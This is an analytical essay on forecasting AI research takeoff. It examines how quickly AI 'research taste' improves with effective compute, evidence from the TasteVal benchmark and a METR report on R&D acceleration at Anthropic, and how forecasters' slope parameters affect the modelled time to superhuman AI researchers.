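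If a small model can overtake a much larger one after training that takes little compute, effective compute isn't the only thing that determines taste. But this could be a one-off gain. Suppose fine-tuning adds one SD to every model. AI would reach the top human level sooner, but the slope, meaning the number of SDs gained per OOM, would stay the same. The slope would change if larger models gained more from the training than smaller ones, or if companies kept finding new data that improved taste without improving anything else. Fine-tuning models of several sizes on the same data would help settle whether the slope changes.

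For now a one-off gain seems more likely, because these studies compare trained models with models not specially trained for the task. A one-off gain could still distort the trend on TasteVal. If developers began training models for research around December 2025, the multiplier would rise steeply for a while and then more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn instead raise the possibility that the leading companies are not yet training for experimental taste, in which case the gain is still to come.

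### Performance on ordinary research work

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that TasteVal may overstate how well AI would do in ordinary research. Its tasks have clear scores and require no real-time coordination with other agents. They also need only a single chip, far less than frontier development uses.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely dropped an idea partway through.

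The models also relied on existing ideas, though this may matter less. None of the 540 AI solutions that P-Zero classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human ones. Inventing something new may not be worth the risk in 40 hours of chip time, but Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress on TasteVal may slow if further gains depend on new ideas.

Anthropic reportedly got more favourable results from a test on real research sessions. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, the next step proposed by Opus 4.7 was better than the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's was better in 60%. If the quality of single steps varies as much for AI as for people, that is a gain of about 0.36 SDs of single-step quality. The average quality of a researcher's steps varies less between researchers than quality varies between single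 steps, so the gain would be larger in SDs of research taste, by an unknown factor.

### Taste that goes out of date

The objection that taste comes from running experiments and goes out of date applies to all of these tests and to the model. Suppose a researcher learns from fifty training runs that a certain optimiser becomes unstable in large models. This hunch saves a lot of compute until somebody fixes the instability. After that, the researcher avoids a good optimiser because of an outdated hunch that only new experiments can correct.

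If most taste is like this, an AI's hunches go out of date sooner when the field moves faster. A slope measured at today's pace would then overstate the gains in a takeoff where methods change every few weeks. But an AI can also read the records of every experiment its company has run and share what it learns with all its copies.

TasteVal provides some evidence of how well models learn from new results, because its tasks are new and models have to rely on the roughly 20 to 50 experiments they do in a typical run. In the last 10 of the 40 chip hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. The older o1 often did little more than adjust the settings of its first working solution. So newer models seem better at learning from new experiments, which is the part of taste that shouldn't go out of date.

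Tests on past research are worse at separating judgement from knowledge, because a model may have read how an old idea turned out, or at least know which methods became popular afterwards. One way to reduce this problem is to hide parts of recent papers. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test in which models saw the main claim of a paper and had up to 64 tries at guessing its other experiments. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers, but four papers are too few to show that taste doesn't improve with effective compute. A commenter found mistakes in the post's claims about which models had memorised a paper, although he doubted that any had.

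Models can also be tested on forecasting. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives them only the evidence available before a cutoff date and scores their forecasts of what happened later. This prevents leaks if the model's training data also stops before the outcome. But models released at different times have different training cutoffs, so on a fixed set of questions a newer model has fresher knowledge as well as more effective compute. A slope fitted to these scores would attribute the effects of both to compute.

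TasteVal may have a milder form of this problem. GPT-4 was tested in a simplified setup where it could only describe experiments. It also dates from 2023, so some of its low score may come from a lack of newer methods in its training data. Training models of several sizes on data with the same cutoff would separate the effects of knowledge and judgement, but only an AI company could afford to do this with frontier models.

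## How strongly takeoff speed depends on the slope

Suppose a company has automated all of its research and then stops adding chips and coding labour. Training compute and experiment throughput stay constant, so effective compute grows only as fast as software efficiency S, and taste is proportional to S^m. The model's equation for software becomes

rate of change of S ∝ S^(1−β) × S^m

Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate:

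growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

When m is greater than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating (the taste-only singularity). When m is smaller than β, progress continues but slows down.

The same two numbers determine how sharply the pace changes. The AI's research speedup is proportional to its taste, so doubling the speedup takes 1/m doublings of S. Over that stretch the growth rate of S changes by a factor of 2^((m−β)/m). Each doubling of the speedup therefore takes b times as long as the one before, where

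b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the December post's median values, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, as the modellers reported. b can't fall below 0.5 however steep the slope is, but takeoff at that limit would be extremely fast. If the first doubling took six months, all the later ones together would take another six.

### How close the forecasters are to break-even

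Setting m equal to β and solving for the slope gives the break-even value:

break-even slope = 3.09 × β / log10(M)

With β at 0.315 and M at 3.7, the threshold slope for a taste-only singularity is 1.71 standard deviations of research taste per tenfold increase in effective compute. All the published slopes are higher, yet Lifland's median case in December had no taste-only singularity.

Slopes measured per year of AI progress would explain this, and there is now some direct evidence that they were measured that way. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forum post that adapts the November 2026 version of the model, gives its slope as 3 SDs per year of progress at the 2025 pace. In August the modellers put the current pace at 15 ECI points a year. At that pace, a slope of 3 SDs a year and a taste ratio of 4 would double taste every 7.7 points, which is close to the roughly 8 points implied by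 Kokotajlo's parameters.

Calculated from the December values, a year of progress is then about 1.56 OOMs, so the published slopes must be divided by 1.56. Lifland's slope falls from 2.1 to 1.35 SDs per OOM, slightly above Greenblatt's 1.2. At 1.35 SDs per OOM, an AI would need about 200 times more effective compute to go from median to top researcher, rather than 30 times. The two slopes inferred from TasteVal fall from 1.5 and 5.2 to about 1.0 and 3.3.

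| Forecaster | Published slope | SDs per OOM | Break-even SDs per OOM | Each doubling of the speedup, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 1.35 | 1.71 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, from August 2026 | 2.3 | 1.48 | 1.62 | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 1.73 | 1.52 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 1.93 | 1.62 | 11% shorter |

The table uses Lifland's December β for everyone, though the others may have chosen different values. All four cases are close to the line, so a modest change in either the slope or β can move any of them across it. With a β of 0.45 and a taste ratio of 4, the break-even slope would be 2.3 SDs per OOM, which is above every forecaster's median. The modellers describe their estimate of β as "fairly aggressive".

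### What the simulations show

Lifland's December simulations drew each parameter from a range, and 38% of them had a taste-only singularity. In 17% of the simulations, b was below 0.7, which is roughly its value in the April 2025 model. A b of 0.7 requires m to be about twice β.

Takeoff took less than a year in 26% of the simulations and less than three years in 43%, with a median of about five years. So a taste-only singularity doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. If b is 0.95, for example, progress barely accelerates.

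Takeoff can be fast even when m is below β, because compute keeps growing in the full model. Lifland's December medians put m below β, but with plenty of coding labour, software progress still accelerates until software efficiency is growing about 13 times as fast as compute, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

Lifland forecast a faster takeoff than his simulations produced. He put 30% on a takeoff of under a year and 60% on one of under three years, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would move towards research that needs less compute. His median forecast was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

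### How much the slope matters compared with other parameters

The modellers published a sensitivity analysis with the December model. The commenter who summarised the model under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* took from it that the time from AC to ASI is "very sensitive" to the slope, and described no other parameter that way for takeoff. But six others could each stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years:

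- The number of median-to-top gaps above the best human researcher that an AI must climb to become a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- The growth rate of software efficiency in 2024, which probably matters because it helps to determine β.
- The top-to-median taste ratio.
- The slowdown in research if a company had only a tenth of its experiment compute.
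- The speed of research with unlimited coding labour, for which the modellers' 90% interval runs from 2 to 201.
- The research taste of an AI on the day it becomes an AC.

A simple calculation covers the step from the top human researcher to the superintelligent AI researcher, assuming fixed compute, Lifland's December medians and no ceiling on taste. Doubling the slope makes this step about four and a half times shorter, and halving it makes the step 19 times longer. Halving has the larger effect because a lower slope means the AI needs more OOMs to reach the same taste, and each OOM takes longer than the last. In the full model, growing compute would reduce the slope's effect considerably.

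When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's rate of taste improvement in the full model with the faster recent trend from TasteVal, the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The change is smaller than the simple calculation suggests, partly because some of the time until ASI comes before AC, when AI taste has little influence on the company's progress.

Takeoff speed also depends on when takeoff starts. A commenter noticed that a small change to a parameter for the growth of coding time horizons lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four, though that parameter should affect only the period before AC. One of the modellers then changed a different time-horizon parameter until AC arrived at almost the same date, around the start of 2040. Takeoff took four years and two months in both cases. He attributed this to compute growing more slowly in later decades, which leaves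 a later takeoff with less new compute to draw on, but he added that the parameters could also affect the efficiency of automated coding.

Early takeoffs also tend to have steeper slopes in the model. In the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, b was below its April 2025 value 35% of the time, about twice the overall rate. This is partly because the modellers assumed that fast progress in coding and fast progress in taste go together. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early takeoffs should be faster. He argued that if AC comes late, companies will have built up vast amounts of compute, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

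### Waiting for a training run

Until August 2026, the model assumed that every software improvement raised the AI's abilities immediately. A real company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from most new algorithms. The August version simulates the leading company's training runs, so a discovery made during takeoff doesn't raise the AI's abilities until a training run uses it.

The delay has little effect while progress is slow but a large effect in a fast takeoff. Suppose b is 0.7 and the first doubling of the research speedup takes three months. The next four doublings would take about 2.1, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7 months. If training a new model takes a month, the feedback loop can't keep up with that schedule, however good the AI's taste is.

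The modellers reported that the change made takeoff "somewhat slower" and reduced the chance of a very fast one. They also took it as a warning that the model might be missing other delays. Halstead allowed for such delays in his own forecast by giving a 25% chance that takeoff takes at least six months, regardless of the simulation's results. A steeper slope adds little speed once training time is the bottleneck.

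### The November 2026 update

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed employee surveys and data on training compute, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had expected little new evidence about takeoff within a year.

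The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. It is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's result into a 1.7x acceleration from AI alone (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's simulations, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The 1.7x estimate also put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August the group had thought reality was moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's speed. If the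 1.4x figure is right instead, AI's share is only about 1.3x, and the result is much less surprising.

The group's simplest new forecast, the "research taste linear extrapolation", assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace without accelerating further. Its date for SAR is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. A rough version of the calculation doubles Kokotajlo's 3 SDs a year to 6, for twice the 2025 pace. An AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would then cover the 3.09 SDs to the top in about six months and reach SAR in March 2027. Starting one SD lower adds two months, so with this slope a July date implies a start about two SDs below the median researcher. That seems low for models that beat the best expert on TasteVal, though ordinary research is harder than TasteVal's tasks.

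For a second forecast, the group kept the full model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulation that didn't match the 1.7x acceleration. The median date for SAR in the remaining simulations was February 2027. In these simulations, AI usually had about the same research taste as the median researcher in September 2026, and automation provided further speedup.

Other simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the group's forecasters now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

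It is unclear whether the slope caused the errors in the earlier forecasts. The group's first listed explanation concerns coding by AIs that are close to AC, and Lifland and colleagues stress that their analysis is preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. A large acceleration today could come from AI having better taste than they thought, without that taste improving any faster per OOM. Information about the rate of change would help distinguish better current taste from faster improvement. When the group also required simulations to match a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, the forecasts moved later, because the surviving simulations had slower growth. Filtering also can't reveal an error in the model's structure, because it only selects the rare simulations that happened to match.

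In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks the METR report makes an intelligence explosion moderately more likely. He follows the feedback loop from AI ability to research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to ability, and concludes that AI ability increases research labour much more than he had thought. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should instead conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected. In the AI Futures model, a larger effect of AI ability on labour suggests better coding or a higher m, while more progress from research effort suggests a lower β. A higher m and a lower β both make a taste-only singularity more likely. In a later version, Davidson notes that stronger coding could explain the speedup, in which case the slope might not need to change.

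He is more cautious about the middle link. Doubling speed without a serious compute bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so a company can't discover them without more training compute.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises an economist's objection that experiment compute is a likely driver of the acceleration, even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation. More chips for experiments would raise throughput without any improvement in taste. The filtered simulations would then attribute to AI some progress that came from chips, and their February 2027 date would be too early. Tadepalli also points out that METR's evidence covers only AI research, so it doesn't show that an AI that excels at AI research can quickly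 come to excel at everything else, which may require data from other fields.

### Averages, separate skills and parallel work

The objection that a mean understates the best researchers matters for the period from AC to SAR. In the model, mean taste rises 3.4-fold, from 1.09 at an all-human company to 3.7 at a company of SARs. But if the best person at the company already chose every experiment, replacing everyone with SARs would add nothing to its taste. The objection doesn't affect the condition for a taste-only singularity, which applies once AI has replaced everyone.

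Real companies are presumably somewhere in between. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a company of top researchers would be 4 times as fast as a company of median researchers, but only 2.5 times as fast as a real company. If those guesses are comparable, a real company is 1.6 times as fast as a company of median researchers, while the model's mean gives only about 1.1. The model would then overestimate how much AI taste shortens the time to SAR.

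The model also leaves out complementary human and AI skills, which have the opposite effect. Including them would speed up progress before SAR, but probably not much afterwards, when humans have little left to add.

Using one slope for all of taste may matter more. ronbodkin split taste into two skills: picking small-scale results that still work at large scale, and judging whether a measured gain reflects real value. The second is hard to train because its answers are hard to check. If both skills improve by 3 SDs per year of progress, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures median of July. If the second improves by only 0.5 SDs per year, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. The 0.5 is an assumption, but the weak results on choosing research directions make it worth taking seriously.

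A company can also do only so much work in parallel. A larger cluster lets researchers run more experiments at once, but they still have to wait for one round of results before designing the next. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this problem by allowing only one experiment at a time. The AI Futures model already discounts parallel coding labour, but Kokotajlo said he still wanted to think more about bottlenecks in serial speed. Better taste could reduce the number of rounds, though it can't make a training run finish sooner.

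The commenter who summarised the model suggested that superhuman researchers might instead coordinate better than people and lose less from working in parallel. They might also find ways to run each experiment with less compute. A modeller agreed that AIs and humans should ideally have different penalties for parallel work. The existing penalties come from estimates of how human researchers would fare with ten times the compute or unlimited coding labour, so they may not apply well to a company staffed by AIs.
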